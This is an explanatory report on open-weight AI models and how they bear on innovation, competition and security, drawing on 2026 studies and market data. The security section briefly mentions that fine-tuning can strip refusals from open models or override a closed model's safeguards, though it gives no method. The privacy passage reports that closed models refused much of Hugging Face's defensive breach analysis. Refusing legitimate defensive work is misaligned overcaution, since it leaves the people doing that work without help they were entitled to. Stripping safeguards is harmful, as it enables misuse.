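# Open foundation models: balancing innovation, competition and security when future risks are unknown

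## What open foundation models are and which interests are at stake

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let others use these closed models only through a website or a paid service. Others release open-weight models, loosely called open models, whose weights anyone can download from the internet.

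Publishing the weights matters because they are the expensive part of a model. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that cost and can go straight to fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, or a clinic to write up medical notes. Somebody else can use the same method to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper from the same month, gives this freedom to fine-tune as the reason weights deserve particular attention in AI governance.

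Anyone can download an open model, but the largest ones run only on costly hardware that a hobbyist may not have. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that, on a widely used index of capability, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores twenty-three below.

### Degrees of openness

Most of these models are not open source, although people often call them that. In software, the term means that the public gets the source code with few limits on its use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has written a version for AI that requires the weights, the code and "sufficiently detailed" information about the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none met the data requirement. A restrictive licence can also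 keep a model from being open source. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source because the licence is too restrictive.

A fully open-source model is released with its weights, training data and training code, and with no restrictions on use. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, as an example. A Swiss public consortium has also released a fully open national model, trained on public supercomputers. Bengio and colleagues describe several levels of access between fully open models and those that never leave the company.

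| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | No access to withdraw |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's app or website | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
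| Open-weight | Download, run and change the model | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) | No |
| Weights, data and code, with licence limits | Also study how the developer trained it | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |
| Fully open source | The same, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) | No |

A model's position in the table matters a good deal to researchers, because training data can help explain its answers and reproducing it from scratch requires nearly everything. But the weights are enough to run and alter a model, so most policy arguments concern the step from the fourth row to the fifth. That boundary is less clear than it looks in the table, because customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service can sometimes override its safeguards too.

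### What a developer gives up

A company that runs its model on its own servers can see what customers ask for. If it notices that an account is probing for ways into a power company's network, it can close the account. Once the weights are public, the model runs on other people's machines and the developer sees none of this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source. Their framework has some credibility because the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Tse and colleagues concede that closed developers, too, have only a narrow view of what people end up doing with the answers.

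The developer also loses the ability to update copies of the model that people have already downloaded. When a closed provider finds a flaw, it can change the model on its servers and every user gets the fix. The developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Many will not, and the flaw will remain in every product that still uses the old version.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists revoking access and shutting the system down among the controls that a closed developer keeps and an open one does not. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can still remove a model from its pages, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers. It does not stop a determined one, who needs only one surviving copy.

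A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them once they are public. A company that waits before publishing loses some months of whatever good the model would have done. A company that regrets publishing can no longer limit the harm itself, so Tse and colleagues advise that hosting sites, other developers and the people who run defences must take over that work. This asymmetry is a reason for care before publication but not, on its own, a reason never to publish, since months of delay can harm people who have no other access to a capable model. Keeping a model closed also does not guarantee that it stays closed, because thieves can take the weights.

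### The question that NTIA asked

The US government asked for public comment on this problem in February 2024. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had told the Secretary of Commerce to consult on powerful models with "widely available" weights and to report back. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, ran the consultation. Its request for comment, published in the Federal Register (2024), contained nine groups of questions. Some were basic, such as whether weights become "widely available" when 10,000 organisations have them, when a million do, or only when they are on the open internet. NTIA also asked whether control could be regained over weights that had already got out.

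In its eighth question, NTIA asked how governments, companies and individuals could make decisions or plans about open foundation models today that would still be useful later, "given unforeseen risks and benefits". In a follow-up, it asked how to address or balance the "potentially competing interests of innovation, competition, and security". NTIA received more than 300 comments. In its report that summer, it advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict open weights for the time being (NTIA, 2024).

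The word "potentially" in that follow-up matters because whether the three interests conflict depends on the case and on how one defines them.

Innovation is the making of new knowledge, products and uses, whoever makes them. NTIA had in mind small businesses, universities and underfunded entrepreneurs that could adapt a large model but never train one. Openness could also hinder innovation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that free models may take revenue from the companies that pay for training, and so weaken the incentive to train the next model.

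Firms that train models compete with one another for customers, and so do the many more firms that build products on those models. NTIA expected open weights to help competition mostly in the second group. Competition among product makers can be strong even when few firms supply the models. For example, a thousand start-ups may compete fiercely to sell legal software while all building on models from the same two suppliers.

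### Two meanings of security

Security causes the most confusion of these interests, because people use the word for two different things. One is preventing misuse, such as using a model to break into computers, defraud pensioners or work towards a biological weapon. The executive order was aimed at this kind of risk. It covered "dual-use" models, which it defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

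The other is a country's or firm's control over the technology it depends on. A hospital that relies on a closed model has to consider what happens if the supplier raises its prices, goes bankrupt or has to stop serving foreigners because its government orders it to. A supplier can also run out of computing capacity. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later for this reason (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, after which other companies could run the model on their own machines.

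These two kinds of security conflict over whether a supplier should be able to withdraw access to a model. People worried mainly about misuse want a responsible company to keep this power so that it can cut off criminals, but people worried about dependence want nobody to have it, because the company could also cut off a hospital or a country.

A country that builds its public services on a rival's open weights has only partial control over them. It can keep using the copies it has, whatever the rival does, but it still relies on the rival for the next version and takes on any flaws in the current one.

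In the summer of 2026, American models broke into Hugging Face, and the company used a Chinese model to investigate the breach. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, presents this as support for the complaint by Clement Delangue, the company's chief executive, that American labs are "building in silos". This is only one case, but it counts against simply equating foreign open models with danger and domestic models with safety. It also supports Tse and colleagues' general point that defenders benefit from having a model they can inspect and run on their own equipment during an attack.

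Values explain only part of the disagreement. CSET observes that people who share a priority often reach opposite conclusions. Some who care most about safety want weights published so that more people can find flaws. Others care most about innovation but doubt that publication helps it much, because so many potential users lack the computing power to use the models. These disputes are about facts, several of which are not yet available.

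### Three unknowns

Nobody knows what future models will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply. Even a finished model is hard to evaluate. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Open-weight models are even harder to evaluate because testers need to assess the most capable version that a well-funded group could later make, rather than the model as published.

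How people will use the models is just as uncertain, for good as well as harm. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. A developer forecasting how its model would be used would probably have missed both, and could just as easily miss a new kind of fraud. Publishing a model also makes this uncertainty last longer, because an open developer has to infer how people use it from downloads, surveys and incident reports, while a closed provider can learn this from its own records.

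The remaining unknown is how fast defences adapt. The harm a model can do depends on whether software companies have fixed the weaknesses it can find and whether firms that make DNA to order screen their orders. Tse and colleagues conclude that the same model can be acceptable to release in one society but not in another, or next year but not this year. In computer security the outlook is disputed. Defenders have to close every gap, because an attacker needs only one. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term. But open models also give defenders better tools for finding the gaps first. Which side gains more depends on how fast each acts, which no one can determine from the model alone.

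Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Open weights make this dilemma harder than it is for most technologies, because a government can repeal a bad rule but cannot recall a model once its weights are public. Each release may add only a little risk to what earlier releases already created, but the total over several years may still be large.

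At the start of December 2026, the strongest public models are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 368, on an index that compares models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. The Chinese lead among open models is clearer in actual use. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, seven of them built by Chinese developers. When CSET surveyed the field in the months after Biden's order, it found the open ecosystem mainly in the United States and allied countries. When NTIA posed its question, Washington could still assume that most of the developers concerned were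 within reach of American law.

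## How open release spreads innovation

Open weights can help the small firms and universities that NTIA had in mind in at least five ways. They save users the cost of training a model, let them keep their data in-house, can be adapted for languages and trades that no supplier serves, let researchers study the model's internals, and stay the same as long as somebody keeps a copy. Some of these gains depend on access to the weights far more than others.

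### Five routes from weights to new work

The simplest way open release spreads innovation is by letting developers reuse training that somebody else has paid for. Microsoft (2026) argued in an open letter that start-ups and universities can build on advanced models "without training one from scratch". MathCoder and WizardCoder, two models built on Meta's Llama, are early examples. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economics paper, reports that Llama trailed OpenAI's GPT-4 by a wide margin on standard tests of mathematics and programming, while the adapted versions came close to GPT-4 or slightly beat it. Developers now do the same with much larger models. According to a Hugging Face report cited in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were modified Chinese ones, though some of the changes only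 compressed the model or fitted it to particular chips.

A company that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send a supplier data it might want to keep confidential, such as the records of a break-in. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion of July 2026, its staff first tried Claude Opus and Fable, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Those models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an attack and launching one. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Nvidia had compressed. Because the refusals drove the switch, the case is better evidence for the value of controlling a model than for the value of privacy.

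Privacy matters more directly to the New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori. Mozilla reports that the broadcaster's licence keeps recordings with the communities that gave them, which would be hard to reconcile with uploading them to a foreign company. The market is also so small that suppliers have little reason to do this work. Open weights make such projects affordable partly because developers can train adapters, which are small add-on modules, without changing the original weights.

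Some research is impossible without the weights. To find out how a model arrives at an answer, researchers record the numbers that pass between its layers, alter some of them and watch how the output changes. An ordinary paid service returns only the output. *Position* (2025), a policy paper on small open models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used Llama derivatives to work on attacks, defences or the inner workings of models. Some of these studies developed sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that a person can often name. Several of the studies' methods later moved to closed frontier models, so the gain extended beyond people who use open ones.

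Scientists also need a model that stays the same, because they cannot repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) extracted every model used in 74,029 papers on computational linguistics and matched the closed ones with their suppliers' retirement notices. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the supplier had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% on at least one already shut down. For 1,348 of these papers, every such closed model had been shut down. These figures are lower bounds, since many papers give only a product name. Only 14% of mentions of closed models specified the exact version, which is a separate problem that publishing weights would not fix.

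### Counting downloads, derivatives and papers

Downloads are the most common measure of adoption. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. But their data count any request for a model's files as a download. A software test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model once and serves it to its whole staff adds one. Lambert and Brand still trust the broad trends because other measures of use move the same way. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calls filtered download counts by far the most reliable measure of adoption, but notes that there are few alternatives. Downloads are also highly concentrated, with 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face accounting for 99.2% of them, according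 to theCUBE Research.

Derivatives, new models made from an existing one, seem closer to innovation, but there is no agreed way to count them. In August 2026 Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face put the number on its site at 151,448 in a report that summer, which Constellation Research quotes. Lambert and Brand use a stricter rule that excludes repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads.

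In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 2.56 million models to trace which had come from which, then sorted the derivatives on Hugging Face by type.

| Type of derivative | What its maker does | Number, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuned model | Trains the weights further on new data | 243,502 |
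| Compressed copy | Stores the weights less precisely, so that they need less memory | 124,908 |
| Merged model | Combines the weights of several models | 14,455 |

Nearly a fifth of these are compressed copies, which help people with modest hardware but add no ability. Wei and colleagues also tested whether derivatives start new lines of development. For each one that had derivatives of its own, they looked at the models that appeared in the next 90 days. Let X be the number built on the derivative but not on its parent, Z the number built on the parent but not on the derivative, and Y the number built on both. Their index is

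$$\frac{X - Z}{X + Y + Z}$$

The index runs from 1, when everyone moves to the derivative, to −1, when everyone stays with the parent. If three later models build on the derivative alone, two on the parent alone and one on both, the score is 1/6. The average over 29,286 models was −0.53, so most developers kept going back to the parent. A raw count of derivatives therefore exaggerates how much is new. However, the index leaves out models that nobody builds on, so it would miss a fine-tuned model that a clinic uses every day if no later model built on it.

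Surveys and traffic records measure actual use more closely. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models reached working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than weak models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that among businesses on the data platform Databricks, the open-weight share of text processed rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November 2026. These figures come from one vendor, and a few large customers could account for much of the increase.

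*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides the best measure of how often researchers use open-weight models. Dunivin searched 21 million full-text articles and trained classifiers to separate papers that used a language model from those that only mentioned one, which left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Of the 2026 papers, 44.0% of those that used a single model family chose an open-weight one, and 87.2% of those that used several families included at least one that was open-weight.

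Dunivin argues against reading this as a turn towards open science. Qwen alone made up half of the open choices in the single-family papers, while use of Llama and Mistral, the main Western open families, fell between 2025 and 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open model. Many scientists may choose open models because they are good, cheap and familiar, rather than because they are open.

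### Which gains needed the weights

None of these figures shows what people would have done without open weights. PyTorch, the organisation behind a widely used AI programming toolkit, still leaves it to future studies to determine whether open AI leads to more start-ups, more patents or more efficient research.

The closest evidence to a controlled comparison comes from the first LLaMA, which Meta introduced on 24 February 2023. *Open Sourcing GPTs* compares weekly activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, between about 6,400 people who had worked on the code of language-model papers and about 4,800 who had worked on popular software unrelated to AI. After the release, activity in the language-model group rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period. The field was already booming, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March. A smaller rise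 remains when the comparison stops before that date, but the data do not show who used LLaMA, and the paper makes no firm causal claim.

The result also supports full publication less than it first appears to. Meta offered that first model only to researchers, under a non-commercial licence, although the weights leaked within about a week. Had the weights stayed with vetted researchers, the release might have had much of the same effect.

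For a company that wants a capable model inside its product, a cheap closed model would often work as well. Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives the example of Lindy, an AI assistant that moved from Claude Sonnet to the open DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money. A cheaper closed model could have saved Lindy as much, though the prices of closed models may depend on competition from open ones. Many customers did not want to switch even at a lower price. MIT Sloan's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* (2026) reported in February that closed models handled nearly 80% of the text on OpenRouter even though open ones cost less.

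Closed suppliers can also meet part of the demand for privacy by contract. Mozilla notes that their standard packages include security and health-privacy compliance and an option to retain no customer data. That will satisfy many hospitals, but it does not help a farmer with no phone signal. A supplier's fine-tuning service could adapt a model to a neglected language, if the speakers accept that the supplier will hold their recordings and decide how long the service lasts.

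Supervised access could replace some research on published weights. A developer would let vetted researchers examine a closed model on its own machines, where most of the same measurements are technically possible. But the developer would choose the researchers, and it has little reason to admit anyone whose study might embarrass it. Good evidence on how much research such schemes yield is lacking. *Position* proposes instead that frontier developers be required to release small "analog" models. Dong and colleagues' data suggest that these would cover much current work, since the median open-weight model in the papers they examined has only 8 billion parameters. Small models would not help anyone who studies behaviour that appears only in the largest ones.

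Of the benefits of open release, a permanent, unchanging version of a model is the hardest for closed access to provide. A company could promise to keep old models running for scientists, though the cost would grow with every model it added, and it could not guarantee that its government would let it keep the promise. In 2026 an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline, as Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) recounts.

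Open weights may also help poor institutions less than their supporters hope, because the hardware to run them is expensive. Dong and colleagues found that when the share of open-weight use in a country's papers was 10 percentage points higher, its GDP per person was 20% to 33% higher, though they warn that this is only a correlation. Use of closed models had the weakest link with wealth, which makes sense if customers of a paid service don't need their own hardware. For some universities, a subsidised account with a closed supplier would be more useful than a free download.

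### Whether weights are enough

James Landay of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, thinks science needs more than open weights. He calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". It lets people run a model but not see what its developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does. Without the training data, researchers cannot study how that data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, or audit how fairly the model represents different populations. They also cannot test new designs at the scale where new behaviour emerges. Few developers besides Ai2 (2026) publish their training data.

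Landay adds that the major advances in AI design, including the transformer behind today's language models, came from published research that others could examine in detail. This is true, but it supports publishing methods more than publishing data. A paper that explains a new design can spread the idea even without the weights or data.

Frank replies that most users do not need to reproduce a model in order to deploy it cheaply and customise it. Brookings also says many users would gain little from knowing how a developer arrived at the weights. This seems right for products, since Lindy needed a model that worked and its customers will not ask about the training data. Frank also argues that the data is just the scrapable internet plus the output of other models. This is less convincing, because a researcher would want to know which pages a developer kept and in what proportions. Dong and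 colleagues accept that scientists can in principle repeat work done on open weights, but describe the models themselves as usable without being open to scrutiny. Open weights are therefore enough for a government that mainly wants new products, but one that wants better science has to ask for the data and code as well.

### Benefits that nobody forecast

In 2022, robotics ranked 40th among about 50 task categories for models on Hugging Face. By 2026 it was second, behind text generation, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Anyone listing the benefits of open models in 2022 would have had little reason to put robot builders near the top. Such lists tend to include existing users who can speak for themselves, such as software firms, and to omit people who discover a use only after they have the model and would never have asked for its release.

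Open models may not bring some of the benefits people expect, such as scientific discoveries. 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% on one test of scientific computing, compared with 63% for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra, and that most of the open models tested scored below 10%. But the number of new science models on Hugging Face rose from about 6,200 to 14,800 between comparable periods of 2025 and 2026. These specialised models may be useful in ways that a test of general ability does not measure, or many of them may be unused.

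Past releases offer limited guidance on how many derivatives a new model will have. Wei and colleagues found that, among models with at least five derivatives, the chance of having k derivatives falls roughly in proportion to $k^{-1.92}$. With an exponent below 2, the average does not settle as the sample grows, because ever larger outliers pull it up. A forecast based on the average past release will therefore be too high for nearly every new model and far too low for the few that attract the most derivatives.

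## How open release changes competition among AI companies

Anyone who can download a model can also sell access to it. When a company keeps its weights private, it decides who may run the model and what they charge. In 2025 customers could buy Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 through five channels, all at the same price. Sixteen companies, known as hosts, ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 on their own machines and charged for its use. A host has not paid to train the model, so it can make money at any price above what it spends on chips, electricity and staff. If it charges much more than that, another host can undercut it with the same model.

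Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tracked prices and use on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (words or parts of words), while open models averaged $0.23 and scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared open and closed models with equal scores and still found the open ones about 90% cheaper.

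It is less certain how much of this gap comes from competition between hosts. Among open models, Nagle and Yue found only a weak correlation (−0.23) between the number of hosts and price. Part of the gap may exist because open models are cheaper to run, but closed developers do not publish their running costs.

During 2025, the number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90, and the number of companies creating models rose from 43 to 85. Demirer and colleagues found that most of the new creators specialised in open models, while the number of closed developers barely changed. Some newcomers use a rival's model to develop their own. According to Fortune (2026), the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model from Moonshot to help build its agent Composer 2, and the American start-up Thinking Machines used a Kimi model to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

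Open models may also lower the prices of closed ones, because customers can threaten to switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports measurable price cuts by closed developers after each major open release. But prices were already falling quickly, and closed developers also compete with one another, so the timing alone does not show that open releases caused the cuts. Nagle and Yue saw little change in prices within each model family in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI released an open model of its own.

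### When the price does not fall to cost

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets it publish the model and still charge companies that host it. Under the licence, which Willison (2026) quotes, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group revenue exceeds $20 million in twelve months. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3 revenue, according to a Reuters report cited in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage in August.

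Giving Moonshot 30% of revenue raises the price a host must charge to break even. A host that spends $7 on computing for every million tokens would have to charge $10. Willison found seven hosts offering K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* later counted at least ten with very similar prices, even though their costs differ, but found no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few customers can run it themselves instead of using a host.

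K3 still faces competition from other models. Fortune listed K3's price at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $4.40 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. If Moonshot's share makes K3 too expensive, many customers can use another open model.

Even among hosts of the same model, the cheapest may not be the best buy. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) measured live services and found differences in quality, speed and availability that changed over time. A customer who wants to benefit from competition between hosts therefore has to keep testing them.

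### How many customers switched

For most of 2025, open models attracted few customers despite their low prices. In Nagle and Yue's data, closed models handled nearly 80% of OpenRouter's text and collected 96% of the revenue. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used orders of magnitude more.

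To estimate what this cost customers, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that were worse and more expensive than an available open one, then calculated what customers would have saved by switching. Extrapolating to the whole market, they put the saving at $24.8 billion in 2025, about 70% of all spending. The estimate is rough because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market and the calculation considers only price and test scores. It ignores other reasons to choose a model, such as reliability and the cost of rebuilding software around a new one. Nagle also holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

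Nagle and Yue also estimated that without open models, the people who used them would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more, because they could have switched to cheap closed models. This assumes that closed developers would have charged the same prices without open competitors. If open models hold those prices down, the benefit of open models is larger than this estimate.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by a Bank of Italy economist, tracked the use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter. Their share of tokens was 64% in January 2025 and 62% a year later, but fell to 23% by July 2026. Their weekly use rose almost fortyfold over those eighteen months, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, but total use grew even faster. OpenRouter makes switching between models unusually easy, so customers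 elsewhere may have moved more slowly.

Shares of tokens are also a poor guide to shares of revenue. According to a Mozilla article in Tech Policy Press, open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. A closed developer can lose many of its cheap, routine tasks and still keep most of its income.

### What stays in few hands

A price war among hosts leaves much of the industry as concentrated as before. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) explain why in *Old Moats for New Models*, drawing on the economics of innovation. A company that publishes its weights gives up much of its appropriability, which is its ability to control the knowledge its inventions generate. But it keeps its complementary assets, the specialised equipment and skills that newcomers need and that established companies can restrict access to. In AI these include chips, data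 centres, private data and access to customers. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect a few companies to dominate.

According to Taboga, a business customer usually buys a complete service, with software that connects the model to the customer's files, a search system that finds current information, and a contract that covers security and breakdowns. A bank that downloads weights gets none of these and has nobody to hold liable when something goes wrong. A large supplier also has years of customers' conversations and corrections to train on, which a newcomer cannot simply buy.

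Stock prices offer some indirect evidence. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, apparently because investors thought cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. When Moonshot unveiled K3, the biggest losers in Taboga's comparison were other Chinese developers that mainly sell models. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, lost 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, lost 0.7% and 1.3%. Other news moved markets on the same days, including a renewed war between the United States and Iran, so Taboga does not treat these figures as effects of the releases. They are consistent with the idea that a new open model does the most harm to companies that mainly sell models.

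The model market itself looks more competitive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* measures concentration with an index that adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly the change from two equal competitors to five. The paper concludes that regulators have less need to intervene for now. That may be true for the sale of model output, but the index does not measure who owns the chips and data centres that the competitors would depend on. *Open for Business* (2023) warned that even the most open models would not, on their own, ensure meaningful competition in AI.

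Azoulay and colleagues suggest policies that would break up complementary assets or give newcomers shared access to them. They also think the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that publishes models to weaken its rivals.

### Why companies give weights away

Companies that publish weights usually expect to earn money from something else. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, and anyone who runs them needs chips like those it sells. A cloud company can rent out machines to run any popular open model, no matter who trained it. Economists call this commoditising a complement: when one product becomes cheap, people buy more of whatever goes with it. OpenAI and Google publish smaller models, gpt-oss and Gemma, while charging for their strongest ones.

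Chinese developers had other reasons for releasing models openly. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that they initially did so to win users, attention and feedback, especially in Silicon Valley. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, thinks they also knew that few people would pay for a Chinese model that was less capable than the best. Ball adds that China lacks the computing power to serve many customers, partly because of American export controls. Moonshot's licence helps with this shortage because other companies supply the machines, and Moonshot asks for a share of the revenue.

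These reasons can change. Meta was the most obvious candidate for the rogue giant when it published Llama, but its leading model in July 2026, Muse Spark 1.1, was not among those that Lambert listed as open-weight. Alibaba, by contrast, had long kept its largest Qwen models for its own cloud service, but announced that month that it would publish one with 2.4 trillion parameters. According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, Alibaba has since prepared a licence like Moonshot's, under which it would ask large commercial users for part of their revenue.

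After a company stops releasing open models, hosting companies can keep selling access to its older ones under the existing licence, but those models fall behind as newer ones come out. A government that relies on open models to keep the market competitive therefore depends on the business plans of the few companies that can afford to train them.

### Whether free models discourage investment

On 17 July 2026, the day after K3's debut, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex" (spending on data centres and equipment). The full post, which onusoz (2026) reproduced, does not say how they deter it. Lambert's explanation is that, besides the loss of revenue that CSET had pointed to, closed developers find it harder to raise money because investors expect them to be worth less in future.

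An invented example makes the argument easier to test. A company spends $1 billion to train a model and earns a gross profit of $100 million a month until somebody publishes a free equivalent. Let L be the length of its lead in months, s the share of the monthly profit that survives afterwards, and T the number of further months for which it lasts. In millions of dollars, the company's gain is

$$100L + 100sT - 1000$$

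| Lead over the free model | Profit during the lead | Profit afterwards | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $1,200 million | None | +$200 million |
| 6 months | $600 million | None | −$400 million |
| 6 months | $600 million | 30% for 18 more months: $540 million | +$140 million |

The company needs a ten-month lead to recover its costs if it earns no profit afterwards. If 30% of the profit survives for another 18 months, it needs a lead of less than five months. Ball's argument is strong if customers leave as soon as a free equivalent appears, but much weaker if many stay. The advantages Taboga describes, such as contracts and switching costs, keep customers from leaving. Competition authorities therefore face an awkward choice, because rules that make it easier for customers to leave could also make the next model harder to finance.

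Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that Ball's position is inconsistent. Free substitutes will do little harm if customers still want the best model, because they will pay for it. Customers who switch have decided that the best model is not worth the extra money, which Stout considers ordinary competition. But this reply ignores when customers switch. In the example, they value the new model highly for six months, and the company still loses $400 million when they all leave. Customers who switch to a free equivalent may also be very glad that somebody paid to develop the original.

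Stout also argues from the history of Linux, a free operating system that does many of the same things as Windows. Linux became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing, yet companies still made money from the products around it. Taboga draws on the same history but adds that open models come from companies rather than volunteers, and that these companies pay for expensive training runs to serve their own strategies. The history of Linux suggests that someone will keep funding open models as long as the models help to sell something else, but it does not show how much funding to expect.

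Ball also predicted that a world dominated by open models would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Stout answers that private companies and volunteers have supplied free software for decades without the state taking over. This is a good reply to Ball's prediction, but it is less helpful on who would pay if a frontier model became too expensive for any company to give away. Ball says that supporters of open models lobbied the White House for a federal data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train and publish models.

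Some American officials see free Chinese models as dumping, the sale of goods below cost to damage a foreign industry. Stout thinks this complaint is nearly self-defeating, because a company that gives its product away has no obvious way to recover its losses by raising prices later. Four days after Stout wrote this, Moonshot published a licence for K3 that lets it charge large hosts. Moonshot could also keep a later model closed once it had enough customers, although those customers could stay with K3 or switch to another open model.

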